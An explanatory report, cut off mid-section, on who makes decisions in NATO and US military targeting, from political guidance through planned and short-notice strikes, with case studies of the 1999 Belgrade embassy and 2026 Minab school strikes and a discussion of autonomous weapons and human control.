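# Who decides on the use of military force, and when: human roles in planned and short-notice targeting

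## What do people decide when armed forces use force?

Military targeting is the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. It begins with political guidance and ends with an assessment of a strike's effects. The person who releases the weapon is one of many people who make decisions during this process.

Take an F-16 fighter that flies at night, under cloud and through heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. It carries JDAMs (Joint Direct Attack Munitions), bombs that steer themselves by satellite signals to coordinates that people have chosen. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, put this mission together as an illustration, largely from interviews with military practitioners. Merel Ekelhof was at the time a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, and the Dutch defence and foreign ministries had commissioned her research. Before the bombs fall,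 people have to settle at least these matters:

- whether to intervene with military force at all;
- what the campaign is to achieve;
- which kinds of target the force may attack, for instance air defences or supply depots;
- whether to attack this particular compound;
- which weapon to use, and how many;
- when to release it.

The pilot decides only when to release the weapon, and a computer suggests the best time. In this weather the pilot will probably never see the compound, and relies on the people who examined and approved the target before take-off.

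Armed forces now make these decisions in very large numbers. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a campaign of strikes against Iran, and some reports put the number of American strikes in the first 12 hours at nearly 900. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes that pace to decades of accumulated data on possible targets. It quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. The paper also observes that public discussion pays far more attention to the technology than to the people, procedures and organisations around it.

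### Levels of command and the people in them

Most large armed forces recognise three levels of command, with political leaders above them. This account follows *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition of an infographic from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

At the political level, a single government, an ad hoc coalition, the UN Security Council, a regional organisation or an alliance decides that military intervention is necessary. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where permanent representatives of the member states sit, makes this decision and issues the political guidance for the campaign. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this guidance as often very broad and vague.

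Strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks. At this level, a NATO joint force commander, the officer responsible for the campaign, approves individual targets. Tactical command, the level at which the F-16 pilot works, directs the units, aircraft and weapons that may come into contact with the enemy.

The levels show where a decision falls. They do not show who prepares it, and much of the work lies in the preparation.

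A commander decides on targets. In NATO practice, staff present finished proposals to a board of military representatives and specialist advisers. The commander then approves a target, rejects it, or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient.

An **intelligence analyst** establishes what a site is, who uses it and whether that information is still correct. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This rough estimate gives an idea of how much a commander's choice depends on other people's work.

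A **targeting officer** (or "targeteer" in military speech) builds the file on each target and takes it through review. In a task called weaponeering, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would produce the desired effect. They also prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike may cause.

A **legal adviser** counsels the commander on whether a proposed strike would be lawful, but the commander makes the decision. Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to make such advisers available when necessary. How much an adviser does in practice depends on training, the type of operation and the culture of the armed force.

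An **engineer** may never hear of the compound. Engineers made their choices before anyone proposed the target, when they designed the bomb's guidance, the computer that suggests when to release it, and the planners' tools, such as DCiDE, a program for estimating collateral damage.

The **operator** releases, activates or supervises the weapon. The operator is the pilot in the F-16 example and may be a sailor at a console on a warship.

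### Planned targets, late targets and direct contact

NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target broadly as an area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce a physical or psychological effect. The United States has entered a reservation and keeps a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the threat. Under either definition, the targeting process can lead to actions other than bombing.

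In deliberate targeting, a force identifies objects or persons early enough to develop, approve and schedule them as targets in its planning cycle. This gives it time to analyse the information more rigorously.

Dynamic targeting deals with objects or people that a force identifies or locates too late for the planned targeting cycle. It follows largely the same steps in less time.

The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by the time available, and says it is a mistake to equate the first with buildings and the second with vehicles. Planners can schedule a strike on most mobile targets if they learn of them early enough, but a bunker discovered only that morning may require dynamic targeting.

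Neither planned nor short-notice targeting covers soldiers who run into an enemy patrol and open fire, or a crew that shoots down a missile heading for its ship. UNIDIR's infographic excludes such direct combat engagement and self-defence. According to Ekelhof, this is because a unit defending itself has less time to plan and fewer policy constraints, and does not go through an elaborate targeting process. The unit must still follow the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons.

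At the political level, "self-defence" refers instead to a state's right to defend itself, which is an exception to the UN Charter's prohibition on states using force against one another. This right concerns whether a country may go to war, and has little to do with whether a crew may shoot back.

### Three legal rules

Once a conflict is under way, international humanitarian law governs how the parties fight. Three of its rules come up at almost every stage of targeting.

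*Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that those who plan and carry out an attack must take to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, such as choosing a different weapon or time, or calling off the strike when the situation changes.

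All three decisions depend on what the decision-makers know, and a commander who reasons correctly from a wrong report can still destroy the wrong building. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, describes how intelligence is used to decide whether something is a military objective, weigh proportionality and choose effective precautions. Voss notes that writers seldom discuss this relationship between intelligence and the law.

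Proportionality also requires judgement, because expected deaths and military advantage have no common unit. HCSS (2025), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, warns that software may reduce this weighing to a numerical computation.

Political authorities may set a non-combatant casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian casualties beyond which a commander must ask a higher level for permission. This threshold determines who can approve a strike, and is easy to confuse with the legal rule of proportionality, which determines whether anyone may approve it. If the threshold is five, a strike that planners expect to kill three civilians for a trivial military gain is under the threshold but still unlawful. A strike that they expect to kill eight may be lawful if the military advantage is great enough, but somebody more senior has to approve it.

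A government may have political reasons to make its rules of engagement stricter than the law requires, but they can never be more permissive.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

Computers are used in this process in two different ways. The first is decision support, in which a system analyses data or proposes targets, priorities or weapons, and a person approves the strike. DCiDE is a simple example. Newer systems use machine learning to sift large amounts of intelligence, and armed forces hope that they will shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it.

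*Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon applies force when its sensors detect something in its surroundings that matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

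This definition excludes armed drones under remote control because, as Excélsior's *Estamos cerca de que las máquinas maten sin control humano* explains, a person decides when and where to use the weapon. By the same reasoning, it excludes the JDAM, a bomb that steers itself to coordinates people chose. It does include anti-personnel mines, an old form of autonomous weapon that contains no artificial intelligence.

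People in this field often describe the human part by reference to a "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting:

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. Developers have claimed this arrangement for some experimental combat aircraft, which would identify a threat and send the data back to an operator for a decision.
- With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. Ship defences against missiles can work this way. In AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC explains that soldiers supervise these systems but do not approve each strike, because the missiles arrive too fast.
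- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation or can intervene. The mine fits this description.

The labels are useful, but they describe only the relation between one person and one weapon in the last moments. The F-16 pilot is in the loop because nothing falls until he or she presses the switch, but the pilot gathers no intelligence on the compound and carries out no legal analysis during the mission. The warship's crew is on the loop and does not approve individual shots, but other people decided beforehand which threats the system would recognise, and somebody chose to switch it on in open sea, where few civilians are near. It is doubtful that, on this cloudy night, the pilot exercises more judgement about the target than the ship's crew does, though anyone who knew only the labels would conclude so.

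### How the question arose

Interest in who decides what grew out of a debate about weapons. In 2014 governments began expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular types of arms. Keeping human control soon became one of their main shared aims, though they differed over what humans should control. States have proposed control over the weapon, its critical functions, each attack, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. Most agree that human control must mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

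Ekelhof objected in 2018 that these discussions, and the contested phrase "meaningful human control" in particular, were limited to the weapon and its operator at the time of use. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* also notes that the study of military AI began mainly with weapon systems.

The talks have not yet produced a treaty on these weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Government experts are to develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

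The infographic in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) was meant to give a wider view of these decisions by showing how those at different levels influence one another and which legal considerations apply to each. It draws partly on *The Distributed Conduct of War* (Ekelhof, 2019), a doctoral dissertation. It shows an iceberg, with the use of the weapon in the visible tip, the decisions that led to it underneath, and the political ones at the base. The table below follows the iceberg from the tip down, and the steps within each row run chronologically.

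| Part of the iceberg | Steps |
|---|---|
| Tactical level, execution (tip) | Find; fix, including positive identification; track; target; engage; assess |
| Tactical level, planning | Target details; weapons and their effects; contingencies; check and modification of equipment; mission briefing |
| Operational level | Objectives and guidance; target analysis; validation; nomination; prioritisation; choice of weapons and collateral damage estimate; approval, with any limits |
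| Strategic level | Overall objectives and end state; casualty threshold; permitted and restricted groups of targets; rules of engagement |
| Political level (base) | Decision that intervention is necessary; political guidance, aims and mandate |

Each step has a note on its military meaning to the left and a note on the law to the right. According to the notes beside "engage", for example, a commander can order, supervise, suspend or cancel the attack at this point, and the situation may legally require suspension or cancellation.

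"Engage" is the twenty-third of 24 steps. The number of steps does not show how much each one matters, and a pilot who calls off a strike overrides all the earlier approvals. The list is also simplified and takes most of its vocabulary from Western doctrine, although UNIDIR considers the underlying ideas applicable to other armed forces.

A more serious gap is that the iceberg leaves out engineers' earlier decisions. It starts with the political decision to intervene and includes technical work on equipment only shortly before the mission, when staff check the equipment and adapt it to battlefield conditions. By then, engineers have long since designed and tested the weapon and decided what its sensors should respond to.

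## How does a planned strike pass from political leaders to the pilot?

NATO plans its strikes in a six-phase cycle that starts with a political aim and ends, for the F-16 pilot, with a set of coordinates. The current text is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, Edition B, 2021). The September 2018 edition of the American manual, Joint Publication 3-60, which NATO lists among its references, had the same six phases. The United States still attached ten reservations to the NATO text, and its personnel follow national doctrine where it differs from NATO's.

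The table shows the order in which a single target would normally pass through the phases, but staff often work on several phases at once and may have to return to an earlier one. The "components" are the air, land, maritime and special operations commands under the joint force commander.

| Stage | Who acts | What they receive | What they decide | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before phase 1 | North Atlantic Council | Military advice and draft target sets | Whether to intervene, against which kinds of target, with how much collateral damage | Initiating directive, guidance, rules of engagement |
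| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | Joint force commander and planners | The council's guidance and the strategic plan | What the force must achieve, and within which limits | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence and operations staff, legal advisers | The annex and intelligence reports | Which objects and persons are valid targets | Lists of validated targets |
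| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons and collateral damage specialists | Validated targets | Which weapon or other means to recommend | Draft prioritised list |
| 4. Commander's decision and assignment | Joint force commander | Draft list and specialist advice | Which targets to approve, and which component takes each | Approved prioritised list |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Component commanders, planners, crews | Their share of the list | How and when to strike, and whether to go ahead | Orders to units, then reports of the strike |
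| 6. Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Crew reports, imagery | Whether the strike had its effect, and whether to repeat it | Recommendations to the commander |

### Before phase 1: the council approves categories

The North Atlantic Council starts the process with an initiating directive that sets the objectives, the end state and any limits on the operation. The Council approves *target sets*, broad groups of things that serve a common function, rather than individual buildings. Ekelhof's examples are ground forces, air defences, ballistic missiles, supply depots, and military or political leadership. A set may include civilian installations, but the force may attack one only if it qualifies as a military objective.

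Ekelhof describes target selection as controlled from the top down, but while authority comes from the top, much of the drafting happens at lower levels. Staff at SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, write the proposed target sets together with the joint force. The Supreme Allied Commander and the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, endorse the sets before the council approves them, sometimes with conditions. If the force later wants to strike something outside the approved sets, the request goes up through the same levels.

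The council also authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation and wants to review some targets itself. NATO calls a target *sensitive* when a planned action against it needs review at the strategic level or in a national capital. Member states can declare further sensitive targets, and NATO asks them to do so well in advance because each national review takes time.

### Phase 1: the commander turns guidance into objectives

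The joint force commander and the planning staff turn the guidance into objectives whose achievement they can observe and measure. They consult repeatedly with the components, which develop their own objectives and propose targets to match. This work produces the targeting annex to the operation plan, which names the officers who may validate targets and those who hold target engagement authority, the power to approve a strike.

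Staff should later be able to trace every target back to one of these objectives. Ekelhof reports that the objectives may be vague or poorly informed, which makes every later phase harder. Ekelhof also cites a US Air Force warning that staff caught up in the daily routine can end up working through a list of targets without a strategy.

### Phase 2: how a building becomes a target

**Analysis** starts with the enemy's capabilities, then moves to individual buildings. In a target system analysis, specialists study a whole system, such as an air-defence network, to learn how its parts depend on one another and which are most critical to it. Ekelhof illustrates the difficulty with an oil refinery. A bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant, and the intervening states may then have to pay for the damage. To disable the refinery by non-lethal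 means, the staff would need someone who understands refineries and someone who understands non-lethal methods, and NATO had few specialists in those methods.

Such an analysis can take many months, so staff would ideally begin in peacetime. Governments find this awkward because it means preparing targets in a country they are not in conflict with. Without this preparation, a force may run out of developed targets within days or weeks and spend the rest of the campaign reacting to events. NATO has set up a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England, which produces target files in peacetime. The risk of preparing early is that a place may change after staff last observed it, leaving its file out of date.

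Analysts then write up each object or person under five headings: identification, location, function, significance and description. For the F-16's compound, they would have to establish its exact location, what happens inside and why that matters to the enemy. Next, they assess how losing the compound would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. When the file meets the standard, the compound goes onto a list of candidate targets.

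**Vetting** checks whether all this is true, including whether the compound is still used as the file describes. Because analysis takes so long, Ekelhof treats vetting as a continuing task and warns that a force that skips it could strike the wrong thing and break the law. NATO removed the word from Edition B because it considers vetting a national responsibility. The doctrine instead uses *quality control*, in which intelligence staff at least one command level above the joint force assess the file's accuracy and seek wider agreement on what the target does.

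**Validation** follows. A Target Validation Board, under the joint force commander or a delegate, decides whether the force should and may strike the thing described in the file. According to Ekelhof, the questions include these:

- Does the target serve the commander's objectives?
- Is an attack consistent with the law and the rules of engagement?
- Is the target politically or culturally sensitive?
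- What collateral damage is likely?
- What would follow if the force left it alone?

The board must also consider how credible the sources are, but it relies on an overview from the intelligence staff to do so. Under NATO's text, staff who are unsure whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action must presume that it does not. This presumption can help only when somebody has a doubt, and the United States denies that it is a rule of customary law.

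The last steps are **nomination and prioritisation**. The components nominate validated targets for attack, and staff from several commands review them repeatedly in a Joint Targeting Working Group. The staff rank the targets by their value to the commander's objectives and present them to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, where the commander decides. Ekelhof, who worked from the previous edition of the doctrine, places all of this in phase 2, but Edition B puts the draft ranking in phase 3 and the approval in phase 4.

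Along the way a target passes from list to list, and its legal and practical standing depends on which list it is on.

| List | What it contains | What it means for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Entries still in development | Nobody has validated the target |
| Joint target list | Validated targets | The target is eligible, but nobody has approved a strike |
| Restricted target list | Validated targets with special limits, for instance on timing or method | A strike must respect the limit unless the authority that set it lifts it |
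| No-strike list | Objects protected by international law or by policy | No strike unless a higher authority removes the entry |
| Joint prioritised target list | Targets the commander has approved, in order | A formal order to the components |
| Prioritised target list | One component's share of the approved targets | The component plans its missions from it |

A restricted target is still a lawful target, whereas an entry on the no-strike list is normally off limits. If the joint force wants to remove an entry from that list, SHAPE convenes its own board and the Supreme Allied Commander must agree. These rules protect a building only if it is listed with its correct location.

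### Phase 3: the weapon and the collateral damage estimate

Weapons specialists then do the weaponeering. They consider whether the force has enough of the right weapon and what it could use instead. They also measure the target's coordinates as precisely as the weapon requires. NATO relies on its members for some of the tools for this work, and the states that use a weapon typically keep its technical data to themselves. An ally may therefore have to accept a calculation it cannot repeat.

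The same specialists prepare the collateral damage estimate. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. A US Joint Staff briefing from November 2009, since made public, sets out five levels. Analysts begin at the first and go on only while a concern about civilians remains:

1. *Initial assessment.* Has the force identified the target, and do any civilian or protected objects lie within the hazard area of the weapons it might use?
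2. *General assessment.* Given the size of the target, would a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs, keep those objects out of danger?
3. *Weaponeering assessment.* Would one particular weapon do so?
4. *Refined assessment.* Would a different fuse, aim point or direction of attack do so, once analysts allow for the shielding effect of nearby structures?
5. *Casualty assessment.* If none of this removes the danger, how many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure, given how many people are there by day and by night?

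Suppose a workshop stands 40 metres from the compound. Analysts might find at level 3 that a large bomb would endanger it, and at level 4 that a fuse delaying the explosion until the bomb is underground would protect it. If the fuse isn't enough, they estimate civilian casualties, perhaps twelve by day and two at night. If the limit is five, the joint force commander could approve a night strike but would have to refer a daytime strike to a higher authority.

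In NATO, the council sets the permitted level, the Supreme Allied Commander may keep part of the authority, and the joint force commander may delegate some of the rest to the components. Member states also have their own limits. A state can place an official in the headquarters to decide on its behalf, and the official refers any target beyond his or her authority to the capital. A strike that meets NATO's limits may therefore still have to wait for one government's decision.

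NATO states that the estimate should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it. The 2009 briefing listed factors that the method leaves out, including weapon failures, delivery errors and passers-by. A more basic limit is that the method counts only civilians near a military target. If analysts have misidentified the target itself, the estimate does not count the people inside it as civilians.

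### Phase 4: the commander approves the list

Officers such as the chief targeting officer, the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the joint force commander at the coordination board, which representatives of the member states also attend. If no change of weapon or method will remove the risk to civilians, the staff present specific options so that the commander can approve or cancel the attack. NATO requires a formal record of decisions and advice, especially in phases 2 and 4.

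The commander then assigns each approved target to a component, not necessarily the one that nominated it. American practice differs in its details. A team in the air operations centre usually drafts the target list, the joint force commander approves it, and staff at the same centre use it to build the air attack plan. The United States has recommended that NATO adopt this model.

### Phase 5: the F-16 on a cloudy night

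Component planners go through much of the same reasoning again in finer detail. They match the target to the aircraft and bombs at hand, and the air component issues an order that assigns the mission. In Ekelhof's example it goes to the F-16 pilot, who receives a target package before take-off. The package typically contains:

- a description of the compound, with what is known about it;
- its coordinates;
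- the collateral damage estimate, which is low provided that the pilot keeps to the planned precautions;
- the recommended type and number of weapons;
- the exact points that the bombs should hit;
- the weather forecast, in this case cloud and heavy rain.

The pilot then flies the mission through the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which crews also use for targets that appear at short notice. Most of these steps involve little work when the target is a fixed building in bad weather. The pilot *finds* the target by following programmed coordinates towards the area from which the bombs can reach it. *Fixing* it normally means confirming with the aircraft's sensors that it is the right object. The pilot cannot confirm this by eye through the cloud, and depends on the aircraft's systems, the guidance of the bombs and the validation that other people carried out in phase 2.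 *Tracking* the compound takes little effort because it does not move.

In the *target* step, a crew would ordinarily weigh the law, the risk to civilians and the risk to its own side, but here staff at the operational level have already done so. The pilot loads the coordinates into the aircraft before or during the flight, together with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should strike. Because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may well have permission to release the bombs without calling tactical command first.

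To *engage*, the pilot presses the release switch (aircrews call this "pickling") at about the moment the computer suggests. The pilot doesn't need to aim the aircraft or hold a laser on the target. Afterwards the pilot can report that the bombs were released and perhaps that they exploded, but other people have to find out what effect the bombs had.

A pilot in this position could still break off if the aircraft developed a fault or headquarters recalled the mission, but could not, on such a night, notice that the compound's use had changed since the last photograph. Before take-off, intelligence staff had identified the compound, legal advisers and the commander had judged that the force was allowed to attack it, and specialists had chosen the bomb and estimated the harm it would cause.

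### Phase 6: what the strike achieved

After the strike, intelligence staff estimate the damage to the target and to the system it belonged to. Operations staff study how well the weapon performed. Certified analysts document the actual collateral damage, and NATO expects the force to keep track of civilian casualties. The staff then recommend either striking again or removing the target from the list, and their findings feed into the next round of objectives.

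The physical damage from a strike is much easier to assess than its wider effect. Ekelhof gives the hypothetical example of an attack on an airfield as part of a broader effort to make a regime look unable to protect its people. Analysts can count the wrecked aircraft, but they will struggle to tell whether anyone's opinion of the regime has changed. Assessments made from the air can also miss civilian harm, which may take investigators on the ground to establish.

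### Belgrade, 1999: the right target in the wrong place

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs (JDAMs) on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs flew to the coordinates they had been given. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency, some 300 metres away.

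Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained the error to the Chinese government in June 1999, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained it to the House intelligence committee in July. The CIA had proposed the target. Its officers had the correct street address but no map that showed the building. Using two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997, an officer estimated the address's location from house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers learn this kind of technique for finding a rough position, but Tenet called it wholly unsuitable for precision targeting.

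The building at the estimated spot was the embassy, which had moved to that district in 1996. None of the databases that reviewers used to verify targets held its new location, so a search for protected buildings around the aim point found none. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking that identified the building as an embassy.

The target then went to the US European Command and the Joint Staff for review. By Pickering's account, the reviewers checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database. The two matched because an analyst had based the database entry on the same mistaken location. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the directorate's headquarters and told working-level colleagues before the attack, but nobody with the power to stop it acted on the warning.

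Having several reviews gave so little protection because they relied on the same database. Suppose that each of three reviews misses one wrong location in ten. If the reviewers consult separate sources, about one wrong location in a thousand will get past all three, but an error in a database they all consult will get past them every time.

This explanation comes from the government that made the error, and China did not accept it. In October 1999 *The Observer*, citing unnamed NATO officers, reported that the attack had been deliberate. American and British officials denied this, and no published inquiry has confirmed it. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in 2000.

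### Minab, 2026: the right place with an old description

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials gave figures of 168 to 180, which nobody had independently confirmed when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March.

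The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is strong, although Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. A preliminary American inquiry in March also pointed to American forces. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* story, describes this as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but the story was based on people briefed on the inquiry, not on a public admission.

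According to those people, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had based the target coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the naval arm of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. A barrier and a separate entrance had divided it from the base since about 2016. Commercial satellite images independently confirm the change. The Los Angeles Times describes one from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

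How the old classification survived until 2026 is less certain. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the account of it comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News attribute what appears to be the same set of interviews to Bloomberg, so their reports do not corroborate it. The officials described an accumulation of smaller failures and no single disastrous decision:

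- In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it, but in a system with no connection to the main database from which targeting staff work.
- The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one.
- Some staff expected Maven, the software in which Central Command assembled its targets, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this, and Palantir, the company that makes it, denies that finding such faults is its responsibility.
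- Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had kept the group out of the planning.

The last of these reviews was routine in recent years but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether it would have raised questions about the school. The teams that conduct it start by mapping the civilians around a target, whereas much of the rest of the process started from an entry that classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

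In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not binding, and no court has tested them. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school's position beside the base suggested that civilians were being used as shields. That remains an allegation, and even if true, it would not have relieved the attackers of their duty to check what the building was.

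Further official details may take time to emerge. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military postponed an intelligence review connected with the attack. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who said in October that officials meant to withhold the main report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The account of the internal failures should therefore be treated as well-sourced reporting but not yet an established finding.

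If it is right, the mistake at Minab differed in kind from the one at Belgrade. NATO divides positive identification into two parts, location and function. The CIA had the wrong location for its intended target at Belgrade, whereas the error at Minab was about function, because the missiles hit the intended place but it had been a school for years. A new satellite image would probably have exposed the error at Minab, where the playground was visible from above, but not the one at Belgrade, where the embassy had no visible markings. In either case, a longer review would not have been enough if the reviewers had only rechecked the same record. They needed another source, and the American government had one both times. Diplomats had visited the new embassy in Belgrade, and there was an analyst's note from 2019 on Minab.

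## What changes when a target appears at short notice?

U.S. military staff begin detailed planning for a day's air missions about 72 hours before the day starts. They produce an air tasking order, which assigns crews their missions, normally for 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff usually have about five of these orders in progress at once, from one whose results they are assessing to one whose objectives they are still setting. If analysts learn of a target after the current order has gone out, the force can leave it for a later order or strike it the same day through dynamic targeting.

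Short-notice targeting differs from planned targeting in the time available. In an example from the same doctrine, ground commanders want a bridge destroyed at a set hour to trap enemy forces, so planners schedule the strike. If the enemy advances faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack, the commanders need it destroyed immediately, and the scheduled strike would be too late. The bridge, the bomb and the questions that people have to answer are the same in both cases.

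### How much work exists before the target appears

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, sorts targets by how far planning has got:

- *Scheduled* targets have a planned strike at a fixed time, like the F-16's compound.
- *On-call* targets have a planned strike but no fixed time. Staff may watch an ordinary building, for instance, that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.
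- *Unscheduled* targets, which the Air Force calls unplanned, are already on a list of valid targets, but staff did not select them for the current cycle or did not expect them to be within reach.
- *Unanticipated* targets are ones that nobody expected to find, so they are on no list of valid targets.

Scheduled and on-call targets come from deliberate targeting, while unscheduled and unanticipated targets belong to dynamic targeting. Strikes on on-call targets combine the two, because staff plan them in advance but crews normally carry them out using the dynamic steps. Unanticipated targets are the only ones for which the force has almost nothing prepared. In most other cases, "short notice" means that analysts have known for some time that the target exists but have only just learned where it is.

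The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual includes an example from Afghanistan in 2003. An American-led task force had selected a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and studied its pattern of movement. Radio broadcasts told friendly civilians to keep out of the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Analysts used imagery to assess the risk of collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to attack. The task force counted eight enemy dead. The account, adapted from an article by American officers in an artillery journal, illustrates how the method should work but does not show how often it works that way.

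Time-sensitive targets can be handled through either planned or short-notice targeting. Only the joint force commander may give a target this label, which means that the force will divert aircraft and sensors from other work to strike it and will accept more risk. Mobile ballistic missiles are a typical case, since analysts know that they exist but not where they are. Targets with a separate label, "sensitive", go to a higher authority for review. A target can carry both labels, as a missile site would if a strike on it would exceed the permitted collateral damage.

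The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders have labeled some targets, such as an enemy headquarters, time-sensitive when they were important but not urgent. This can distort decisions about whether and how to strike, because a headquarters that will still be there tomorrow does not require a decision within minutes.

### Six steps in compressed time

Crews and staff carry out a short-notice strike in the same six steps that the F-16 pilot followed: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The formula grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), he predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target "anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess".

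To *find* a target, intelligence staff direct sensors to places where earlier analysis suggests one may appear. A drone crew or a pilot may also come across one. At this stage they need to establish only whether the object deserves a closer look. If it matches a target in the plan, they confirm or change the planned action. It may also be a new target that needs quick attention, or one that can wait for the planners. If they still cannot tell what the object is, they keep looking. If it is not a target, they drop it or put it on the no-strike list.

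To *fix* the object, analysts concentrate sensors on it. They must identify it, locate it precisely enough for the weapon and estimate how long it will remain open to attack. For identification, NATO doctrine requires "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective. If the force cannot reach that standard, the strike stops at this step. In a reservation to the 2016 edition of the doctrine, Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always requires identification this late.

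Short-notice targets are often handled by the combat operations division, the staff in an air operations centre who manage the current day's missions. They may have to take a drone away from another task, which sometimes requires the air component commander's permission.

*Tracking* means keeping the target in view until the strike is over. If sensor operators lose sight of a vehicle behind a building, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again, since the vehicle that comes out the other side may be a different one. Analysts can also run recorded images backwards to see where a vehicle came from. American forces did this in Iraq and Afghanistan to discover bases.

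The *target* step contains most of the decisions. The combat operations staff must do in minutes what boards and specialists do over days or weeks for a planned strike. They check the law, the rules of engagement, and the restricted and no-strike lists, estimate the collateral damage, and make sure that friendly troops and aircraft are out of the way. A problem with any of these checks can stop the strike, as can the person who holds target engagement authority.

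In the *engage* step, a commander or controller sends the order to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew or controller confirms that the target is hostile and keeps watching for changes. If a bus pulls up beside the target, for example, someone should suspend the attack. In the *assess* step, sensor operators and analysts report whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against ordering a second strike based on this early assessment, except after a confirmed miss.

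The steps can overlap, and a single armed drone may be able to carry out the first five and begin the sixth. The approval process can then be much shorter, so fewer people outside the crew and its immediate commanders look at the evidence before the weapon is released.

### Who may approve the strike

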